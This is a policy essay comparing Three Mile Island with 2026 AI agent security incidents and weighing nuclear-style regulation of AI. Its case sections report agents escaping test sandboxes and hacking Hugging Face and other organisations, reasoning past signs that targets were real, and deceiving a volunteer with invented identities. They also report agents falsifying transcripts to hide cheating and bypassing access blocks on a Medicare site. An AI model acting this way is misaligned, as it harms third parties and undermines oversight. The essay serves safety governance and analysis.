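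### Early rules and rules made after accidents

The nuclear case gives limited support to the idea that early rules protect an industry. American reactors already had licences, inspectors and thousands of pages of requirements in 1979, and the public still turned against nuclear power. Even with those rules, the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach the operators who needed it. Early regulation would protect AI companies mainly if it prevented accidents, or if people believed the regulator's assurances that a system was safe.

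Some evidence suggests that people will accept good standards in place of a ban. Most Americans in 1979 approved of a temporary halt to new reactors, but few objected to further licences under stricter standards. Similarly, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative. But answering a poll commits people to nothing, and a company that had just had an accident would find it harder to persuade them that the standards were real.

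The Three Mile Island accident led to better operator training and to INPO, both of which probably made plants safer, so it is too sweeping to conclude that accidents produce bad rules. The accident may also have led to costly delays and to more coal burning in Tennessee. But reactor costs had nearly tripled before it happened, so governments and companies could make nuclear power expensive without an accident.

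Timing is a more practical problem. By August 1979, supporters of nuclear power had regained 18 of the 25 points they had lost in the Harris poll. If a legislature starts designing an AI regulator after an accident, much of the public pressure may be gone before the bill is ready. A legislature that already had a tested proposal could act in the first few months and would have less reason to improvise.

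## The AI security incidents of 2026 as case reports

During 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to their work. OpenAI has described one of its own accidents as a "warning shot". An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Most of these agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards to see how much the models could do.

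### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. In July, agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The test includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

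OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Most already had the codes they needed, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

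Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after the main break-in began.

OpenAI could have known much sooner, because in late May one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed part of the company's research system, security staff removed the access they knew about. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI rebuilt the system by July 8 and resumed testing, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

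The intruders reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials, according to The Record. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first disclosure that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

### The cases Anthropic found in its own records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Each test asked Claude to find a hidden code on a fictional network. Anthropic's instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,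 the contractor that ran the test environment.

The three models behaved differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside systems and gave the model access to a security company. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated.
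- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these intrusions took place in April. Anthropic identified all three cases on July 24, contacted the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic later found a fourth case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January, and nobody discovered it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

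### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project.

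AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. In a report published a week later, the institute said it had found no resulting harm, because the volunteer had refused the code, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

In some runs, the instructions mistakenly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

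### The Australian Medicare website

In June, an OpenAI agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics site for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The agent was doing ordinary research on public spending on medicines, not taking a hacking test.

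OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after its model accessed a Medicare portal, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on September 24 and said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. The government may have caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

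Both sides said they had no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim when the case became public. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

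### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called Astra out of concern that hackers could use it. Under the company's new procedures, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

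Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23 and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate their test environments, check that each task has a solution, state clearly what is off limits, and monitor every run as it happens.

The pauses were costly because they delayed products and research, but the companies themselves chose what to pause and when to resume.

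American officials responded mostly by writing letters. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked both companies about their security, and Representative Greg Casar wanted their chief executives to testify. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing.

In Australia, OpenAI apologised and promised a local task force (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). The prime minister's department also reviewed the case, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers the government's own readiness, companies' duties to report such incidents, and the criminal law.

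The European Commission has gone further than the American authorities. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's intrusions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the EU's enforcement powers. The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. In early December the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

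The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these tests (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses that argument, it could fine companies over the models they sell but not over accidents during testing, when most of these intrusions happened.

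### Five comparisons with Three Mile Island

| | Three Mile Island | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical harm** | About half the core melted; roughly one expected cancer death | None reported; agents took data and credentials |
| **Precursor events** | Davis-Besse, 18 months earlier | Agents reaching the internet at OpenAI, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face |
| **Who detected the failure** | A supervisor at the plant, after more than two hours | The victim, the tester or the developer, after days or months |
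| **Who had power to investigate** | The NRC, and a presidential commission that could compel testimony | The European Commission, if its law applies; American authorities had only sent letters and requests |
| **Whether findings reached competitors** | The Davis-Besse warning did not; the findings on the 1979 accident did | An outline within days, details after five weeks |

The AI incidents did less harm, but that is only partly reassuring. The reactor vessel and the building around it held at Three Mile Island, whereas the isolation at OpenAI failed. The damage at OpenAI stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Agents with the same access and a destructive task could have done much more damage.

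The precursor events were similar in that some people had seen the problem, but those who most needed to know about it had not heard or had not understood. There were warnings outside OpenAI too. Xbow, a company whose agents look for security holes with its clients' permission, revealed in July that one of its agents had broken into a system and stolen credentials seven months earlier, after staff forgot to switch on its safeguards (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recorded dozens of other incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Perrow's point about hindsight applies to these warnings too.

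Detection was worse in the AI cases. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the accident, but more than 100 alarms alerted them to it. Anthropic's January intrusion set off no alarm that anyone acted on and took about seven months to come to light.

The Kemeny Commission also had much more investigative power than the outside investigators at OpenAI, who were there by invitation. It could question witnesses under oath without the consent of the plant's owner. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh complains that the public has to depend on OpenAI's goodwill for information.

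The AI companies did much better at learning from one another. Babcock & Wilcox had 13 months to pass on Dunn's warning and never did, whereas Anthropic was searching its own records within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic later used the details OpenAI published to build simulated tests for its own models. However, rival executives had to press OpenAI in public for more information (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)), and the full report did not come out until August 26.

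Sharing information would have helped even more in the spring. Meta and OpenAI have each disclosed that, in a test involving Irregular, a model with unintended internet access broke into a real organisation that had the same name as a fictional target. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did the same. All three companies used Irregular as a contractor, much as Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had the same reactor supplier. If any of the companies had spotted the mistake the first time and told the others, some of the later intrusions might not have happened.

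### Test-lab mistakes or early losses of control?

Several security experts think people set the tests up badly. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion" (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*). Testers could have cut the machines off from outside networks or watched the runs more closely. OpenAI's later experiments support this view. Giving a model the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack the test infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

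The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, treats the incidents as early losses of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). IST chose Level 2 because the agents' actions had spread from test environments to real systems, and because in every case agents had gained unauthorised access or resources. It considers the AISI case the most worrying because the agent also deceived people.

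IST does not think the agents had any aim beyond their tasks. It identifies three conditions the cases shared: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. Someone who blamed the test set-ups would list much the same conditions.

The mistaken set-up explains Anthropic's three cases best, since Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the models behave as intended). But a month later, it blamed both operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

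An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training can produce this behaviour. The company trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

The Hugging Face case is harder to blame on carelessness alone, because the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The Medicare case is harder still, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. Some of the investigators also say better security will not be enough as agents become more capable (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)).

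Both readings can be true, as they were at Three Mile Island, where the accident was preventable and the operators lost control of the reactor for several hours. The readings differ more in what they imply about the future. If agents stay inside well-isolated and closely monitored tests as they become more capable, the mistakes were probably the larger problem. If they keep getting out, or keep ignoring limits during ordinary work, it will be much harder to blame the test set-ups.

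### What the companies' own reports cannot establish

The published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unapproved actions in ten of 122, or about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

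The total number of incidents is also unknown. Companies can report only what they find, and Anthropic's first search missed the January case. A company that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose and might look safer than Anthropic.

The records are not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, apparently to hide cheating from the scoring program. The investigators also had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

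A company cannot easily give an impartial account of what would have prevented its own accident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve that monitoring, which might work less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

The outside investigation filled some of these gaps. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.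 They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their findings.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. That left out the warning signs in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. The Kemeny Commission traced the Davis-Besse warning's path through Babcock & Wilcox, but no outsider has published a similar account of what happened at OpenAI between late May, when one team saw agents on the internet, and July 8, when the company restarted the tests.

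## Which nuclear safety mechanisms would carry over to AI

OpenAI could limit the outside inquiry into its July accident to 18 days because no law gave anyone the right to look further. The owner of Three Mile Island could not limit the inquiry into its accident in this way. Some people want governments to treat AI companies more like reactor operators. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes a former safety lead at OpenAI who wants "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before each release. Whether a nuclear rule would work for AI depends on whether AI companies meet the conditions that made it work for reactors.

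### What Hatz's review found

To find works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web, then checked the reference lists of the works that qualified. A work had to engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. The 43 that qualified deal with four problems:

- how people tried to control nuclear technology in its first years
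- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Hatz argues that much of the research applying nuclear history to AI does not need the two technologies to be similar, in response to critics who often say that software and reactors are too different to compare. For example, Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI developer cannot leave safety work until the end and count on secrecy to keep rivals away in the meantime. Stafford and colleagues combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI can also be instructive if it is clear why it would fail.

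This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of warnings and ideas. But most of the works on domestic regulation propose borrowing actual designs, for which similarity matters a great deal. These works may also be optimistic partly because of how Hatz chose them. A writer who studied reactor regulation and found nothing in it that AI regulators could borrow might have made no recommendations, and so would not have qualified.

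### Licensing on a safety case

The NRC can judge a reactor before it runs because the design stays much the same for decades, engineers understand the physics, and the plant poses little danger until workers load the fuel. AI models meet these conditions poorly. Companies replace them every few months, nobody can work out a model's abilities from its design, and a model can do damage before its release, as several did in 2026.

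Licensing in stages would deal with part of this. The NRC has traditionally issued a construction permit and, years later, an operating licence. An AI regulator could approve a company's plans before training, then examine its evidence before staff used the model and again before customers did.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a safety case limited to threats that could kill thousands of people. The developer would break a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack, into narrower ones that testers can check. One example is that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. The best models of 2026 would fail that test. Their developers would have to argue instead that safeguards prevent misuse, which is harder to establish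 because hackers keep looking for ways around them.

A company can also leave anything it would rather not discuss out of its safety case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before Fukushima, where formal compliance existed alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. The paper proposes that companies record how they dealt with awkward findings and why they accepted the remaining risks.

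American officials have already used something like a licensing power on Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios, they admit in private that a completely hands-off approach will not work, although the administration publicly opposes anything like "an FDA for AI". But they have no published standard from which a company could know in advance whether it will pass.

AI regulators would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so an overworked agency would let models through by default. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, cannot operate without a licence, however long the review takes. This protects the public better but makes slow reviews very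 expensive.

### Estimating the odds of an accident

Probabilistic risk assessment works fairly well for reactors because valves and pumps fail at steady rates, and many plants use the same kinds. AI agents have no comparable failure rates. The rates of misbehaviour that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 differed nearly 2,000-fold, so an assessor can't use either to predict how the next model will behave in ordinary use.

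Unlike reactor engineers, AI developers can run the same system thousands of times at little cost. If a new model completed 141,000 test runs without breaking into anything, testers could be 95% confident that its true break-in rate, under the same conditions, was below about one in 47,000 (3 divided by 141,000). But if the model then carried out a billion tasks a week, a rate just below that limit would still mean more than 21,000 break-ins a week. The estimate would also be invalid if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

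Multiplying failure rates is also risky because AI safeguards may fail together. Suppose three monitoring models each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only once in 1,000 times. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss about one action in 20. Reactor assessors have the same problem with parts that share a power supply or a manufacturer, but they have decades of records showing how often such parts fail together. Hackers will also look for the monitors' shared blind spot.

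AI companies could still use probabilistic risk assessment to find weaknesses, as long as nobody relied much on the final risk estimate. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study identified weaknesses well, despite its faults. A company that listed every way an AI agent might reach the internet would probably find some it had overlooked.

### Inspectors on site

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can walk around, read the logs, sit in on meetings and ask why a repair is late. The job could also work at AI companies, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. Placing 20 inspectors at each would take 100 people, fewer than the 157 that the NRC aimed for after Three Mile Island. Recruiting them would be harder, since they would need skills that the companies pay extremely well for.

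Inspectors would spend their time on test settings, security alerts and decisions about internal use. An inspector at OpenAI might have heard in late May that agents had reached the internet, and asked before the July tests whether anyone had closed the route. But inspectors can miss what is happening in front of them, as they did when operators slept at Peach Bottom.

The most detailed current proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would give outside auditors access to model internals, training processes, staff, and records of how the company uses its computing power. It sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's own statements and is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only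 at the top level, so a legal right of entry would not be enough today to catch a developer determined to hide something.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model. This supports having auditors present continuously, because findings from an annual visit would be out of date within weeks.

One proposal is to use private auditors, under a body that could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with so few developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Government inspection looks better for daily work, because a company should not be able to replace an inspector who asks too many questions. Private specialists could still run the more unusual tests.

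### Reporting and investigating incidents

Nuclear plant operators have to tell the NRC about an emergency within an hour of declaring it, and about many smaller failures within eight hours, even if nobody was hurt. This works because the rules define in advance what operators must report, and because plants are similar enough that a faulty valve at one is relevant to the others.

AI companies are similar enough too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had nearly the same accident with the same testing contractor. Defining an incident is harder, because an AI system can go wrong in many ways. Ortega solves this by counting any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety case. A company that had claimed its agents could not leave their test environment would have to report the first agent that reached the internet, even if it had not attacked anybody.

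Ortega's plan would require the company to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, demand access to the model and relevant documents, and order every developer with the same weakness to fix it. In 1978, nobody used such a power to get Dunn's warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The 2026 incidents expose two gaps in the plan. First, it applies to publicly released systems, but most of the intrusions happened during testing. Ortega notes that companies could also write safety cases for internal use, and a law would now have to require this. Second, the 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January intrusion, so a reporting rule would have had no effect until August unless another rule had required the company to monitor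 its tests.

Ortega would let one agency both investigate accidents and order the repairs. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. This separation is worth copying because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to an accident, as the NRC's did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

### The Price-Anderson Act

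Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 so that victims of a reactor accident would get money quickly and companies would not avoid nuclear power for fear of ruin. Each site must carry private liability insurance ($500 million since 2024). If claims exceed that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the cost, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing, and Congress would decide whether to pay the victims more.

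The owners have never had to use the shared layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. A much worse accident could exhaust both layers, since compensation for Fukushima has already cost several times the two layers' combined $16 billion.

The shared layer gives reactor owners a direct financial interest in one another's safety. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. But owners owe the same amount per reactor however well they run it, so this layer does little to reward an owner's own care.

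Copying these numbers for AI would produce a very small fund, because five developers paying $166 million each would add only $830 million to the first layer. To match the nuclear total, each would have to promise about $3 billion, which the largest could probably afford. But no fund of this kind could cover a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, and a company that knew its losses were capped at $3 billion might take too little care to prevent one.

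Kierans and colleagues see the liability cap as a possible reward. A federal body could certify companies that met demanding standards, and only those companies would get limited liability. Kierans and colleagues would also keep the nuclear principle that operators are liable for what third parties do if poor security made it possible. An AI company would then have to pay if a thief stole a poorly guarded model and used it to hurt people.

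Trout finds insurance most promising as a way to make companies safer when catastrophic accidents would hurt people who are not customers. A developer whose chatbot gives bad answers loses users, so it already has a commercial reason to improve them. It has much less commercial reason to prevent a model from escaping and damaging a stranger's computers. The developer may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, or too optimistic to prepare for one. Insurers could correct some of this by inspecting the company, setting conditions for coverage and charging more for worse risks.

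Insurers do not always promote safety. Trout cites some that set prices too low to win business, and others that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. To prevent this, Trout proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that only it owned. With one insurer, developers could not shop around for the least demanding terms, although they might still agree to keep the terms easy. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

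### An INPO for AI

Reactor owners shared the cost of accidents and also inspected one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Several writers think AI companies should inspect one another too.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. They conclude that voluntary schemes can make good use of companies' expertise and resources, and offer five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. They chose two industries in which industry groups had been key to improving safety, so their evidence is better at showing how self-regulation can succeed than how often it does.

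In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and calls nuclear self-regulation a blueprint. If an accident at one company would discredit them all, each has a reason to stop the others from being reckless. But companies are also hostages when, as Bhardwaj describes, they feel compelled to follow a rival that pushes ahead recklessly. AI companies face both pressures, whereas reactor owners faced mainly the first.

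Competition is the biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries. In 1979 most American power companies had a regional monopoly, so a company did not lose customers when its engineers helped another company's plant. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that an AI company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Anthropic has already dropped a safety guarantee for new models, citing competitors that were "blazing ahead".

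Executives know about this problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July Sam Altman called pacing AI development "in everyone's interest." But in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone can sincerely prefer restraint and still race.

INPO survived the arrival of competition in the late 1990s, when it was almost twenty years old and its members had seen their plants improve. Competition may therefore be a bigger obstacle to starting such a body than to keeping one going.

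Shared technology also helped. American plants use a few similar reactor types, so an engineer from one can recognise a problem at another. The industry still develops tools together. In August 2026, for example, the company Atomic Canyon launched an AI assistant for nuclear plants that INPO and two other industry organisations had helped to develop (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026).

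AI companies also use similar methods, but the differences are valuable secrets. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's training process could take ideas worth billions of dollars back to Anthropic. An AI version of INPO would need permanent inspectors who were barred from working for a rival for some time after leaving. Engineers on loan from other companies could still review less sensitive matters, such as how a company isolates its tests and responds to alarms. The 2026 incidents suggest that they would be most useful in these areas at first.

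Whether joint inspections are worth paying for depends on how much one company's accident would hurt the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspections cost each company $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious accident at a rival from 4% to 2%. If such an accident would cost each of the other companies $5 billion, for example because the government halted all releases, the inspections save each one an average of $100 million a year and are worth paying for. If each would also gain $3 billion from customers leaving the rival, its net loss from the accident is only $2 billion, and the inspections save it an average of $40 million a year, which is less than they cost.

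Reactor owners could hardly gain from a rival's meltdown because households could not switch power companies, but an AI company might gain from a rival's accident because people can switch chatbots in minutes. Still, one AI company's problems can also affect its rivals. American officials restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because it resembled Anthropic's restricted models, and the European Commission questioned both companies. If a government responded to one company's accident by tightening the rules for all of them, each would have a stronger reason to support inspections.

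INPO also had the backing of the NRC. At Peach Bottom, the company's leaders left only after the NRC had closed the plant. The White House accord provides no such backing. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list has one company inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

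Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the broader case against relying on the industry. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he focuses on how to make AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. Wheeler and Blair Levin called for enforceable standards that apply to everyone in a 2024 article for Brookings, arguing that companies that cut corners would otherwise start a "race to the bottom". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

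INPO's history supports Wheeler on this point, since INPO succeeded in an industry where the government could close a plant. It also suggests that a regulator benefits when companies in the industry hold each other to high standards, because INPO could put pressure on chief executives in ways the NRC seldom did. Thomas would combine the two by letting the industry write binding rules under government oversight, as American stockbrokers do. Every company would then bear the same costs, so careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage.

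OpenAI also says it wants a regulator. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until Congress passes such rules, an AI version of INPO could embarrass a reckless company but could not get anyone to stop it.

The nuclear industry also had an insurer with leverage. The NRC requires owners to insure their plants against damage, normally for at least $1.06 billion per site, and the owners' joint insurer sees INPO's reports. A company that ignored INPO could therefore have trouble with the insurance it needed to operate. AI developers have no such requirement. They also have less property to insure, because a meltdown can destroy a reactor worth billions, whereas a company whose model causes harm still has the model. Only liability for harm to other people could give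 an AI insurer similar leverage, and Trout does not expect the right kind of insurer to appear unless governments intervene.

AI companies already have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical guidance on testing and safety policies and funds outside research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This resembles the way INPO passes lessons between plants, but it involves no inspections or ratings. Sharing information is also little help with a failure that nobody has noticed.

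The forum could become more like INPO if governments made membership a condition of a licence and the members hired independent inspectors. It would still have far fewer members than INPO. If one of six or seven companies left, the scheme could collapse, so the others might give a troublesome member a lenient report to keep it from leaving. Keeping ratings confidential, as INPO does, encourages candour, but most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies and would have no way to check that the inspections were serious. Giving the regulator access to every report would preserve some of the candour and reduce the temptation to be lenient.

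### What national regulators could do alone

All of these mechanisms could operate within one country, as they did for American reactors. Each would leave something undone beyond its borders.

| | What a national regulator could do alone | What would need other countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | Forbid a company to train, use or sell a model on its territory | Stopping the same model abroad |
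| **Risk assessment** | Require one from each developer | Pooling records of failures |
| **Resident inspectors** | Station staff at the companies it licenses | Seeing inside a rival country's companies |
| **Incident reporting** | Receive reports, investigate and order repairs | Warning victims and regulators abroad |
| **Liability and insurance** | Require cover and set rules for claims in its own courts | Making sure foreign victims get paid |
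| **Peer inspection** | Make membership a condition of a licence | Including foreign developers |

Warning foreign victims would be the easiest international step. After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across a border. A similar treaty for AI would require a government to pass on a report to the affected country as soon as it learned that an AI agent had broken into systems there. Australia waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare intrusion. The treaty would require a reporting office in each country, but no foreign inspectors.

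Nuclear liability rules would take longer to adapt to AI. An international convention on nuclear compensation, in force since 2015, generally sends claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened and has its members contribute to a fund for extra compensation. A reactor accident has an obvious location, but if an AI agent running on American servers damaged a hospital in Kenya, governments would first have to agree on where the accident took place. Kenyan courts would be more convenient for the victims, but American courts could more easily make the developer pay.

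The World Association of Nuclear Operators already runs international peer inspections of reactors. Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which Hatz reviews, suggests how far AI companies could do the same. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because explaining it properly risked exposing sensitive information. American and Chinese developers could therefore warn each other about simple mistakes, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, long before they would let each other examine how they train their models.

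National regulators cannot verify that a rival government enforces its own rules. An American agency that refused a licence would want to know that its Chinese counterpart would have refused one too, but neither country would let the other's inspectors check on their own terms. To fill this gap, Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries.
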